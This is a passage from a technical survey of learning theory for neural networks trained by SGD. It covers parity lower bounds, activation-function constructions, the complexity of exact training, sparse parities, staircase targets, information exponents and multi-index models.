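|S| ≥ 72 · max{ ln(6Nnσ), ln(5Nnσ²(T + 1)) }.

The correlation between the network's output and the parity then stays below exp(−|S|/18), except with a probability that is also exponentially small in |S| for reasonable step sizes. The failure comes from training rather than from the network's capacity, since |S| + 1 hidden units are enough to compute the parity exactly, which would give a correlation of 1.

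The theorem's constants are too large for it to explain the failures seen on short inputs. With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, σ = 0.01 and 100,000 steps, it applies only to parities of at least 1,443 positions, but in experiments, parities of a few dozen positions are already hard to learn. The noise is also large, because each step adds noise with the same standard deviation as the initial weights. After 100 steps, the accumulated noise is ten times as large as those weights. The theorem of Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues allows much smaller noise, but covers only parities on at least half of the inputs.

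Shoshani and Shamir also analysed the square loss, but only for a single ReLU unit. Such a unit cannot compute a parity, but when |S| is even and at least 4, some weights lower the loss from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8|S|²). Noisy gradient descent does not achieve this small improvement unless it runs for exponentially many steps. With more units, the square loss makes the weights of different units interact, and their distribution may lose the rotational symmetry that the proof relies on.

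Ordinary SGD poses a similar difficulty, because its sampling noise depends on the current weights and has no such symmetry. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that fixed parities are hard for SGD on an extremely broad class of architectures, but leave open which architectures it includes.

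## Activation functions and the cost of exact arithmetic

Most of the results on random initial weights concern ReLU units, but the theorem that SGD can imitate any sample-based learner uses an activation function that Abbe and colleagues designed for the proof. Their argument does not apply to ReLU networks in which SGD trains every weight. The activation function also affects the time needed to compute a gradient exactly, which is polynomial for ReLU but probably much longer for deep networks that use a function as simple as x².

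### An activation function with a flat middle

Abbe and colleagues call their function a "stage-wise ramp". It has five linear pieces:

| Input a | σ(a) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Below −3 | −2 | 0 |
| −3 to −1 | a + 1 | 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | a | 1 |
| Above 2 | 2 | 0 |

The outer pieces of σ keep training from changing the weights of the circuit that chooses the queries, as flat pieces did in the single-example construction. Every unit in the circuit receives a total input of at least 4 in absolute value, where σ is flat, so the gradients for the circuit's weights are exactly zero. An average of exactly zero rounds to zero, so rounding cannot change these weights either.

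The middle piece is for the parts of the network that SGD does change. Each stored answer occupies one weight at the start of a short chain of units leading to the output. The step that stores the answer also changes the other weights on the chain, because their gradients are non-zero too. The chain must then stay closed for the rest of training despite these changes.

To make this possible, the chain splits into two parallel units, which both feed into a gate unit. A control unit closes the chain by driving one parallel unit to 2 and the other to −2, and by subtracting ½ at the gate. If w and w′ are the weights from the parallel units to the gate, the gate's input is

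2w − 2w′ − ½.

At the start w = w′ = 1, so the input is −½, in the middle of the flat piece. The gate outputs zero and passes no gradient back.

When the chain opens to store an answer, the exact gradients of w and w′ are equal by symmetry, but the computer may round them differently. Each rounding error is at most 3ρ/4 and the step size is 2, so w and w′ end up at most 3ρ apart. Once the chain closes again, the gate's input is therefore within 6ρ of −½. The network version of the theorem requires ρ < 1/12 because this keeps the input between −1 and 0, where the gate stays shut. If σ sloped at −½, the difference between w and w′ would let a small signal through, and later steps could corrupt the stored answer.

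Rounding also makes the stored answer easy to read. The weight can rise only by a whole number m of grid steps of size ρ, and another group of units converts m to binary. With ρ = 1/16 and m = 6, the inputs to four such units are −18, 30, 6 and −6. Their outputs are −2, 2, 2 and −2, which stand for 0110, the binary form of 6.

### Why ReLU needs frozen weights

ReLU units can reproduce the values of the ramp. With r(a) = max(0, a),

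σ(a) = −2 + r(a + 3) − r(a + 1) + r(a) − r(a − 2).

But the flat pieces now depend on cancellation between units, and training can destroy it. At a = −½ the first two ReLU units output 2.5 and 0.5, and the total is −2 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 0. Both units are active, so their output weights have non-zero gradients whenever the network's output is wrong. Suppose one step lowers the constant and these two weights by 0.1 times the value each multiplies (1 for the constant). The constant goes from −2 to −2.1, and the weights from 1 and −1 to 0.75 and −1.05. At the same input the total is now −0.75, and the slope is −0.3 instead of 0.

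The cancellation still holds if the designer is allowed to freeze the weights inside each group of ReLU units. Abbe and colleagues note that SGD on ReLU networks can then simulate any sample-based or SQ learner, under the same precision conditions as before.

For ReLU networks in which SGD trains every weight, they prove only limits on what the networks can learn. A sample-based learner can imitate the training, and so can an SQ learner when bρ² is large enough, because those theorems allow any activation function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. They do not prove the converse, that such networks can imitate every sample-based learner. They suggest, without giving details, that using large weights with small steps, or clipping large gradients, might protect a network from unwanted changes. The positive results for fully trained ReLU networks are much narrower, such as the one for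 learning the full parity from ±1 initial weights.

### Training with exact real numbers

The activation function also affects how hard it is to compute with a network exactly. The decision version of ERM is to determine whether any weights bring a given network's total loss on a training set down to a given threshold. This is NP-hard even for very small networks. If the weights may be arbitrary real numbers, it is complete for the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. The typical problem in this class is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class contains NP, and complexity theorists generally believe that it is larger.

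A small system shows where the extra difficulty comes from:

u = 1, y + u = x, x · y = 1.

Substituting gives y² + y − 1 = 0, so y is (√5 − 1)/2 or (−√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618 or −1.618. Both are irrational. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The natural certificate here is the solution itself, but irrational numbers cannot be written as fractions. This particular y can be described by its equation, but no one knows how to give a short, checkable description for every system.

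Networks produce such equations easily. If the units in a two-layer network pass on their weighted sums unchanged, a signal from input to output is multiplied by two weights, x and y. With a single path, an example with input 1 and label 1 has zero loss only if x · y = 1, and a second path adds another product to the left side. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete for two-layer networks of this kind with hand-picked connections between the units. They conjectured that fully connected networks are just as hard to train. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, confirmed this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs.

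Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) extended the result to other activation functions in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* by adding equations of the form x = f(y). Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) point out in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* that if f involves exponentials, there may be no algorithm that always answers the question.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow suggest that completeness helps to explain why networks succeed on problems where combinatorial methods such as linear programming fail. This is doubtful, because the weights of every trained network have finitely many bits. This limit affects even Abbe and Sandon's first emulation network, where successive weights on the memory chains differ by a factor of √3, so a computer cannot store them all exactly. Their noise-tolerant version avoids the problem.

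### Training with weights of limited length

Doron-Arad and Mossel therefore restrict the weights to fractions whose total length in bits is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the problem's description. If the number of layers is constant, ERM then belongs to NP, because the weights are a short certificate and a computer can evaluate the loss exactly in polynomial time. In deep networks, the difficulty depends on the activation function:

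| Task in a deep network | Polynomial activation of degree 2 or more | Piecewise-linear activation, such as ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any weights reach the target loss | #P-hard | NP-complete |
| Find a chosen bit of one gradient entry | #P-hard | Polynomial time |
| Find the sign of one gradient entry | Probably no efficient algorithm, even a randomised one | Polynomial time |

The class #P consists of counting problems, such as finding how many of the 2ⁿ possible inputs make a formula true, whereas the corresponding NP problem is to decide whether at least one does. If deep ERM with polynomial activations were in NP, a hierarchy of complexity classes above NP would collapse to its second level, which few researchers expect. The result on signs is weaker because it assumes that NP problems have no efficient randomised algorithms and also needs an unproved conjecture about programs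 that compute polynomials.

### Why squaring is expensive

Multiplying two numbers roughly adds their lengths, so squaring doubles the length. Suppose each layer has one unit with activation x² and weight 1, and the input is 3/2. The successive values are 9/4, 81/16 and 6561/256, and the number of binary digits after the point doubles each time. In a ReLU network in which every weight is 3/2, the values are 9/4, 27/8 and 81/16, and each layer adds only one digit:

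| Layers | Digits after the point with x² | Digits after the point with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 41 |

A ReLU layer multiplies each computed value by a stored weight, whose length does not grow with depth. An x² activation multiplies each computed value by itself, which roughly doubles the value's length at every layer. Both networks take only a few lines to describe, but with x² the exact output after 40 layers would fill more than a hundred gigabytes.

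Even very long numbers can be easy to handle. Repeatedly squaring 2 gives a number that in binary is a 1 followed by a long row of zeros, and a computer can keep track of the number of zeros. The difficulty arises when multiplications alternate with additions and subtractions. Doron-Arad and Mossel rely on an earlier theorem that finding a chosen bit of the final result is #P-hard for short programs that start from 1 and at each step add, subtract or multiply two earlier numbers.

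A network with polynomial activations can run such a program. Ordinary weighted sums do the additions and subtractions, and squares give products:

x · y = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²].

For x = 3 and y = 5, this is ½(64 − 9 − 25) = 15. Other polynomials work as well, because sums of shifted copies of them can produce a square. With cubes, for example,

a² = (a + 1)³ − ½(a + 2)³ + (1/9)(a + 3)³ − (11/18)a³.

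In ERM, training could produce weights other than the intended ones, so the proof adds examples that only the intended weights, or equivalent ones, can fit. It repeats each of these examples b + 1 times, so that misfitting any of them adds more than b to the total loss. It then adds b copies of one main example, whose loss is 0 if the chosen bit of the output is 1, and 1 otherwise. The smallest possible total loss is therefore 0 if the bit is 1, and at least b otherwise.

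For gradients, the construction multiplies the program's output N by an extra weight w, set to 0. With label −1 and the square loss, the loss is ½(wN + 1)², and its derivative at w = 0 is N. Computing this gradient entry is therefore as hard as computing N. Starting the program from a tiny fraction instead of 1 can keep every value in the network between −1 and 1, but the digits after the decimal point are just as hard to compute.

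### What the hardness results leave open

Doron-Arad and Mossel stress that their instances are worst cases and that exploding gradients in practice are usually not hard to compute. Their result for ERM uses an unusual loss function, which extracts one bit from a very long number, and a network in which every unit is both an input and an output. With the standard hinge loss, they show only that ERM is as hard as finding the sign of the program's result.

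Smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid remain unclassified. The multiplication trick works for polynomials, but Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that it fails for functions such as √x and 1/x. If the network rounds each unit's output to a fixed number of bits, the computation is no longer hard for any activation function that is easy to evaluate, including x². Since real hardware rounds after almost every operation, a deep network with x² does not take exponentially long to train. The hardness result applies to the exact gradient, and in the worst case the rounded gradient may not have the right sign.

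The positive result for ReLU covers one gradient step from given weights, but exact arithmetic can require a great deal of computation over many steps. Consider one hidden ReLU unit with both of its weights equal to w, input 1 and label 1. The output is w², and a step of size 1 replaces w by w(2 − w²). Starting from ½, the weight becomes 7/8 and then 553/512. The number of digits after the point triples at each step, so after 40 steps there are about 10¹⁹. Rounding the gradients to a grid, as in the model of Abbe and colleagues, prevents this growth because each weight moves only by whole multiples of γρ. An argument that treats many steps of SGD as a polynomial-time algorithm therefore needs some rounding, even for ReLU.

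Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that their results may help explain why piecewise-linear functions are popular. But smooth functions are common too. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, mention tanh in recurrent networks and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in language models such as BERT and GPT.

### Learning tanh networks from rounded values

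Grohs and Trödler ask how many samples a learner needs when the target is a tanh network of known size. The learner has unlimited computing time and may choose each input based on earlier answers, which makes it more powerful than SGD. Its only limitation is that the computer returns zero whenever the target's value is below some threshold.

In their example, each target is a network with 15 inputs between 0 and 1, 12 layers of weights, and 45 units in each hidden layer. It has about 21,500 weights and constants, and no weight is larger than 2. The computer treats values below 10⁻⁶⁹ as zero. Even with 10⁷¹ samples, every learner has a worst-case error of at least 0.49 on some target.

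The proof builds networks that are close to zero everywhere except in one tiny region. The first layers compute a number that is positive inside the region and negative outside it. Later layers amplify the difference by repeatedly applying tanh(ka) with k > 1, which pushes any positive number towards a fixed value and any negative number towards the negative of that value. With k = 2, the number 0.01 becomes 0.02, then 0.04, and after ten rounds about 0.956, while −0.01 becomes about −0.956. The last layer shifts the result so that the output outside the region is almost exactly zero.

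There are so many possible regions that m samples miss at least half of them. If the samples miss the target's region, the learner receives only zeros, whether the target has a bump there, a dip, or nothing. It must give the same answer in all three cases, so it is badly wrong in at least one.

The result depends on measuring error at the single worst input. PAC learning uses the average error, which a bump in a tiny region hardly affects. For root-mean-square error, the lower bound in the same example shrinks at least as fast as 0.5/√m and is below 0.005 at 10,000 samples. The bound on the VC dimension of networks with fixed-length weights still guarantees a small average error from polynomially many samples.

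The error stays at 0.49 or more even with a threshold of 10⁻³⁰⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶⁹ and up to 10¹³ samples. The network can also add a constant to its output, so that values outside the region are close to that constant instead of zero. Standard 64-bit arithmetic then loses differences smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶ of the value, which makes the bumps even easier to hide.

This proof requires some rounding because a tanh network that is exactly zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. A ReLU network can be zero in one region and nonzero elsewhere, and Berner, Grohs and Voigtländer had already proved a similar limit for ReLU networks with exact values. For worst-case error, the ReLU bound falls slowly as the number of samples grows, while the tanh bound stays constant until the number of samples becomes astronomically large.

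## Targets that depend on a few inputs or directions

Ordinary networks can provably learn many targets that depend on only a few of their inputs. Unlike the earlier construction for products of k coordinates, they do not have a hidden unit for every possible subset, so SGD must find the k relevant inputs. The theorems show how it does this and, for fixed k, what power of n this takes. They assume that the inputs are uniformly random bits or independent standard Gaussian coordinates.

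### Sparse parities

When the target is a parity p_S on a small set S of k positions, the first gradient contains a weak but measurable signal of which positions are in S. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, calculated this signal for a single ReLU unit with all n weights equal to 1, trained with the correlation loss. The derivative of a ReLU is a threshold function, so the gradient entry for weight i is, up to sign, the correlation between p_S(x)·x_i and a function that equals 1 when the inputs have a positive sum. The product p_S(x)·x_i is a parity on k − 1 positions if i is in S, because x_i cancels, and on k + 1 positions otherwise. For odd j, the threshold function's correlation with a parity on j positions is of order n^(−j/2), so the relevant weights have much larger gradients than the others.

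With n = 101 and k = 4, the gradient entries are about 0.0004 for the four relevant weights and 0.00001 for the other 97. Averaging over three million examples reduces the sampling error to about 0.0004, and a few tens of millions of examples are enough to identify the relevant inputs. Rounding the gradient to multiples of 1/256 would erase the signal, but rounding to multiples of 1/4096 would not.

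Barak and colleagues also ran experiments with parities of two to four bits among 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 network configurations, three losses, three distributions of initial weights, and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly.

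The evidence contradicts the idea that this is a random search that eventually succeeds by chance, although it looks like one. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, which never happened in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples SGD drew.

A simplified network shows how steady progress can produce a sudden rise in accuracy. It splits the inputs into k groups with one relevant input each, and multiplies k weighted sums, one per group. Under the correlation loss, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. With k = 3, groups of 100 inputs, and all weights initially 1, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w², while the irrelevant ones stay at 1. A relevant input dominates its group's sum only when its weight is around 10 or more, since 99 random signs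 typically add up to about 10. Growing from 1 to 10 takes 0.9 units of time, and growing from 10 to 1,000 takes only about 0.1 more.

Barak and colleagues' theorem for ordinary ReLU networks covers less than their experiments do. It requires ±1 initial weights and batches of order nᵏ log n, which are large enough for one step to reveal the relevant positions. Training uses about nᵏ⁺¹ examples in total.

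Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, reduced this to order n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. Their network has one hidden layer with activation zᵏ, initial weights of ±1, and fixed output weights of ±1. They train it with sign SGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the downhill direction, or not at all if its gradient entry is below a threshold. Each step of size γ also applies weight decay, which multiplies the weight by 1 − γ.

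With this activation, the population gradient is zero for an irrelevant weight, because the derivative k(w·x)^(k−1) contains no product of k + 1 different inputs. For a relevant weight, the negative gradient equals k! times the product of the unit's output weight and its other relevant weights. In about half the units, the signs make this term exactly cancel the weight decay, so the relevant weights stay at ±1. All other weights shrink towards zero. With γ = 0.1, an irrelevant weight falls below a thousandth of its initial size after 66 steps.

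The surviving weights compute the parity. For k = 2, one unit for each pattern of signs gives

2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂.

The batch must be large enough for the averaged gradient to have the right signs. For k = 3 and n = 100, the signal in a relevant entry is 6, while a single example typically contributes about ±500. Averaging about 7,500 examples reduces the noise to the size of the signal, in line with n^(k−1) = 10,000. The proof uses larger batches, so that with high probability every update has the same sign as the population gradient. The method is then effectively an SQ learner. If each example counts as one query per weight, it makes on the order of nᵏ queries for fixed k, which matches the SQ lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

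According to Kou and colleagues, Glasgow had already proved in 2023 that SGD on a small ReLU network learns a parity of two bits from about n examples. For parities of more than two bits, Suzuki and colleagues had also needed only about n examples, but they needed exponentially many hidden units and training steps.

### Staircases and leaps

A target with simple parts can be much easier to learn than its hardest part alone. For example, SGD on a network learns x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ more easily than x₁x₂x₃ when it is not told which three of the n inputs are relevant. Any method that fits a linear combination of fixed features needs on the order of n³ examples for either target. SGD learns the sum from on the order of n examples, because each term helps it find the next input.

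To see how, take a hidden unit with small weights u₁, u₂ and u₃ on the relevant inputs, a smooth activation σ and output weight 1. While the network's output is close to zero, the square loss pushes u_i at the rate E[f(x)·x_i·σ′(u·x)], where f is the target. Expanding σ′ around zero gives these leading terms:

| Weight | Rate for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | Rate for x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | σ′(0) | σ‴(0)·u₂u₃ |
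| u₂ | σ″(0)·u₁ | σ‴(0)·u₁u₃ |
| u₃ | σ‴(0)·u₁u₂ | σ‴(0)·u₁u₂ |

Suppose all three derivatives equal 1 and all three weights start at zero. For the sum, u₁ grows like t, u₂ like t²/2 and u₃ like t⁴/8, so at time 0.5 they are about 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008. For the product alone, every rate is zero, so the weights never move. Random initial weights of size 1/√n make the rates about 1/n, which is too slow for SGD to learn the product from order n examples.

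Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, turned this into a general criterion for bit-string inputs. A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term adds both x₂ and x₃. These two inputs play the same role, so their weights stay equal, and both remain at zero.

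The property is necessary, and almost sufficient, for a wide network with one hidden layer and symmetric initial weights to learn the target from order n examples. One target that has the property but is not learned is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 leaves this target unchanged, so the network gives x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ equal coefficients, although only x₁x₃ occurs in the target. For any set of terms that has the property, randomly chosen coefficients avoid such failures with probability 1.

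In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz extended the idea to terms that add several inputs at once. Each ordering of a target's terms has a largest number of new inputs added by a single term, and the target's leap is the smallest such number over all orderings. The target x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3, and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because its last term adds four new inputs. For Gaussian inputs, the analogous definition also counts repeated factors.

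They conjecture that a fully connected network trained with one fresh example per step needs about n^(leap−1) steps, or about n steps when the leap is 1. At n = 100, ignoring constant factors, this means about 10,000 steps for x₁x₂x₃ and 100 for the staircase. The conjecture excludes the same kind of exceptional coefficients as before. They prove a version of it for Gaussian inputs and certain sums of nested terms.

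Their experiment used random bits, n = 100, 300 hidden units and the target

x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄.

The error fell in four stages, after roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps, in line with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) found that a few simple differential equations roughly predict such error curves for Gaussian inputs of unequal variance, though their derivation is not rigorous.

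### The information exponent

Gaussian inputs have no preferred coordinates, so theorists study targets that depend on a few unknown directions. A single-index model has the form g(v·x), where v is an unknown unit vector and g is called the link function. A multi-index model is a function of several such projections. Since x is standard Gaussian, z = v·x has the standard normal distribution.

Hermite polynomials serve the same purpose for Gaussian inputs as parities do for bit strings. The first few are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, and any two are uncorrelated. Let h_k be the k-th Hermite polynomial divided by √(k!), so that E[h_k(z)²] = 1. The k-th Hermite coefficient of g is c_k = E[g(z)·h_k(z)]. The information exponent of g is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which c_k is not zero.

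The function g(z) = z³ has information exponent 1, because its first coefficient is c₁ = E[z⁴] = 3. Subtracting its linear Hermite component, 3z, leaves z³ − 3z, which has c₁ = c₂ = 0 and c₃ = √6, so its information exponent is 3. Although both functions are cubic, they give SGD very different signals at the start of training.

Suppose a single unit with the right activation g has a weight vector w of length 1, and let m = w·v. The correlation between the unit's output and the label is the sum of c_k²·mᵏ over all k, which is 9m + 6m³ for z³ and 6m³ for z³ − 3z. For a random w, m is about 1/√n, or 0.01 when n = 10,000. At that value of m, the correlation rises with slope 9 for z³ but only 0.0018 for z³ − 3z.

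Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, determined how many examples online SGD then needs. It uses one fresh example per step and rescales the weight vector to length 1 afterwards. For information exponent k, the number of examples is of order

- n if k = 1,
- n log n if k = 2, and
- n^(k−1) if k ≥ 3,

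up to further logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation explains the power n^(k−1). The gradient from one example has length about √n, and on average its component along v is about m^(k−1). The rest is essentially noise. A step of size γ adds about γm^(k−1) to m, but rescaling the longer vector to length 1 reduces m by about γ²nm/2. To make progress, γ must be below about 2m^(k−2)/n. Doubling m then takes on the order of n/m^(2(k−2)) steps, which is n^(k−1) when m = 1/√n. For k ≥ 3, later doublings are much faster. For k = 2, each doubling takes about n steps, and about log n doublings are needed.

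When k is at least 2, this initial search uses nearly all the examples. Once m reaches a constant, order n more examples bring it close to 1.

### Changing the loss and reusing examples

Targets with large information exponents are hard to learn partly because the gradients of the square loss use the labels only through correlational queries. Replacing each label y with a transformed label T(y) before training can lower the information exponent.

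For y = z³ − 3z, the original label has no linear component, since E[y·z] = 0. But cubing the label gives

E[y³·z] = E[z¹⁰ − 9z⁸ + 27z⁶ − 27z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

The exponent drops from 3 to 1 because large positive labels occur only when z is large and positive. A label of 10, for example, requires z to be about 2.6.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, defined the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. Equivalently, it is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of h_k(z), given the label, is not always zero. The table compares the two exponents for four link functions, with costs up to logarithmic factors:

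| Link function | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Online SGD, square loss | Best efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | 1 | n | n |
| z² | 2 | 2 | n | n |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | n² | n |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | n³ | n |

Damian and colleagues proved that when the generative exponent k* is above 2, polynomial-time SQ algorithms need on the order of n^(k*/2) examples, and they found an algorithm that succeeds with that many. For every value of k*, some smooth link function has that generative exponent. An algorithm with unlimited time would need only on the order of n examples for any of them.

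Training can transform the labels without a separate processing step. At the start, when the network's output is close to zero, the gradient contains the derivative of the loss at output 0. This derivative is −y for the square loss and −sign(y) for the absolute loss. For the cubic y = z³ − 3z, sign(y) has a correlation of about −0.44 with z, so switching from the square loss to the absolute loss is enough to reveal the direction.

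Using the same examples twice has a similar effect. Suppose that SGD takes two steps on one batch of b examples. In the first step, an example with label y adds a multiple of y·x to the weights of a hidden unit. Since |x|² is about n, this changes the unit's weighted sum on the same example by about c·y, where c is of order γn/b. If b is of order n, c can be a constant. The second gradient then contains

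y·σ′(w·x + c·y) ≈ y·σ′(w·x) + c·y²·σ″(w·x) + ½c²·y³·σ‴(w·x),

which includes the squared and cubed labels. With a fresh example this effect nearly disappears, because two independent inputs have an inner product of only about √n.

In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit a 2024 paper by Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu with using data reuse to learn single-index models. Networks can do this from about n examples when the generative exponent is at most 2.

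For k* above 2, SGD on suitably transformed labels still needs n^(k*−1) examples, more than the optimal n^(k*/2). In *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025) attribute this gap to SGD making no use of the input vector's length, since rescaling every input to the same length would hardly change the course of SGD. They proved that, within the SQ framework, algorithms that ignore the length need running time of order n^(k*). Faster algorithms exploit small variations in length, even though the length alone carries no information about the hidden direction.

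### Several directions at once

The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues, first released in late 2025, shows that a network with one hidden layer learns multi-index models from close to the smallest possible number of examples. The target is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number r of unknown directions. For inputs of length n, the network reaches vanishing error from n^(1+o(1)) examples in time n^(2+o(1)). No algorithm can do substantially better, since even reading n examples of length n takes n² operations.

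The proof uses very small initial weights and an activation with slope 0 and second derivative 1 at zero. The first layer trains by full-batch gradient descent on N examples. With suitable step sizes and weight decay, each step approximately multiplies a hidden unit's weight vector by the matrix

M̂ = the average of ℓ′(0, y)·x·xᵀ over the training set,

where ℓ′(0, y) is the derivative of the loss at output 0. Repeated multiplication of this kind, known as power iteration, amplifies the directions with the largest eigenvalues. In the population version of M̂, only the r relevant directions have non-zero eigenvalues. The finite sample adds noise of order √(n/N) in all directions.

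Let κ be the ratio of the largest relevant eigenvalue to the smallest, with the largest scaled to 1. Initially, each relevant direction makes up about 1/√n of a weight vector's length. After T steps the weakest one has size about κ^(−T)/√n, while the noise has size about (n/N)^(T/2). The signal is at least as large as the noise if

N ≥ κ²·n^(1+1/T).

One step requires on the order of n² examples, as in an earlier theorem by Damian and co-authors, while two steps require n^1.5 and four require n^1.25. But too many steps turn every unit towards the strongest direction, and the network loses the others. To prevent this, the number of examples N must also be at least of order n·log n·T²·κ^(2T), where T is the number of steps. Balancing the two conditions gives T ≈ √(log n / log κ), so the number of steps has to grow slowly with n.

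For the target x₁² + ½x₂² with n = 10,000, κ = 2 under the square loss once the labels have mean zero. Two steps are best, and finding both directions takes on the order of 10 million examples, ignoring constants. This is far more than n because the o(1) in the exponent shrinks very slowly. The theorem's bound on the final error is much looser and becomes informative only for extremely large n.

The paper's experiments are closer to ordinary practice. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, standard random initial weights and batches of 32 to train a network with four hidden units on this target. They found that the smallest α for which n^α examples were enough fell towards 1 as n grew.

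The theorem also requires the loss to reveal all r directions through M̂ from the start. For the sum of z⁴ − 6z² + 3 over two directions, the square loss gives a population matrix of zero, while the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large labels, reveals both directions. For an odd target such as z³ − 3z, the square, absolute and Huber losses all give a zero matrix, so the theorem would need an asymmetric loss. The theorem also excludes "staircase" targets, which have directions that become visible only after the network has learned others. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the proof to these targets.

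They describe a concurrent 2026 analysis of standard gradient descent on both layers (MW26 in their references). It gives the exact multiple of n at which the network begins to find a direction with generative exponent 2, but does not show that training finds all directions or reaches a small error. Label noise is another limitation. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong noise can create a large gap between what is learnable in principle and what efficient algorithms can learn, even when the usual exponents look favourable.

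### What the proofs assume

None of these networks contains a hidden program, but most of the theorems change ordinary training in some way:

| Result | Initial first-layer weights | Activation | Examples per step | Schedule | Precision and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parities, Barak and colleagues | ±1, arranged symmetrically | ReLU | About nᵏ | Special step sizes and weight decay | Exact gradients |
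| Sparse parities, Kou and colleagues | ±1 | zᵏ | About n^(k−1) | First layer only | Only the sign of each entry, or zero if it is small |
| Staircases, Abbe and colleagues | Zero | Polynomial of very high degree | At most order n | First layer, then second | Exact gradients, bounded label noise |
| Leaps, Abbe and colleagues | ±1/√n | Smooth, with non-zero Hermite coefficients | 1 | First layer, then second | Exact gradients, projected weights, label noise allowed |
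| Single-index models, Ben Arous and colleagues | Random vector of length 1 | The target's own link function | 1 | One unit | Exact gradients, weights rescaled at each step |
| Multi-index models, Zhang and colleagues | Very small and random | Smooth, with slope 0 at zero | Whole training set, reused | First layer for a few steps, then second | Exact gradients, no label noise |

Several of these choices were made for the proofs. In the theorem on leaps, training only the first layer never reduces the error much, so the weights would keep growing unless the algorithm projected them back. In the experiments, both layers were trained together without projection. The general staircase theorem uses a polynomial activation of degree 2^(8P) for P relevant inputs, or about 17 million for three. For simple staircases such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, any sufficiently smooth activation works if its value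 and first P derivatives at zero are all non-zero. Barak and colleagues needed ±1 weights and huge batches only for their proof. Exact arithmetic is probably a convenience too, since the signals shrink only polynomially in n when k is fixed.

The results depend more on other assumptions. Kou and colleagues use an activation that depends on k. Their sign steps also depend on the coordinate axes, so the method may fail if the relevant directions lie at an angle to the axes. The choice of loss can change the power of n, as the cubic example shows. Every theorem in the table assumes independent inputs from a known distribution and a target with a fixed number of relevant inputs or directions.

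### Showing the intermediate steps

Even large parities become learnable if the training data include intermediate results. For a parity on eight positions, each example might give the products of four pairs, then the products of two groups of four, and finally the product of all eight. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that SGD on a recurrent network can learn large parities from such data in polynomial time. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) showed that a simplified one-layer transformer can do so in a single gradient step if it receives the correct earlier results while learning each new one. The lower bound for parities does not apply here because it assumes that an example reveals only the final product, which is uncorrelated with every partial product.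 Each label is now the product of two inputs or earlier labels, so at n = 100 there are only 4,950 possible pairs for the first label, compared with about 10²⁹ possible subsets for a parity on 50 positions.

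## Lower bounds for SGD without added noise

Most of the impossibility theorems so far concern an altered form of SGD that adds Gaussian noise to the gradients or allows the worst possible rounding. The theorem about the sum of the inputs modulo 8 covers ordinary SGD, but it relies on a cryptographic assumption. In ordinary SGD, the only errors in the gradients come from sampling. Barzilai and Shamir proved limits directly for this case when the target depends on a few hidden directions.

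### Sampling errors and worst-case errors

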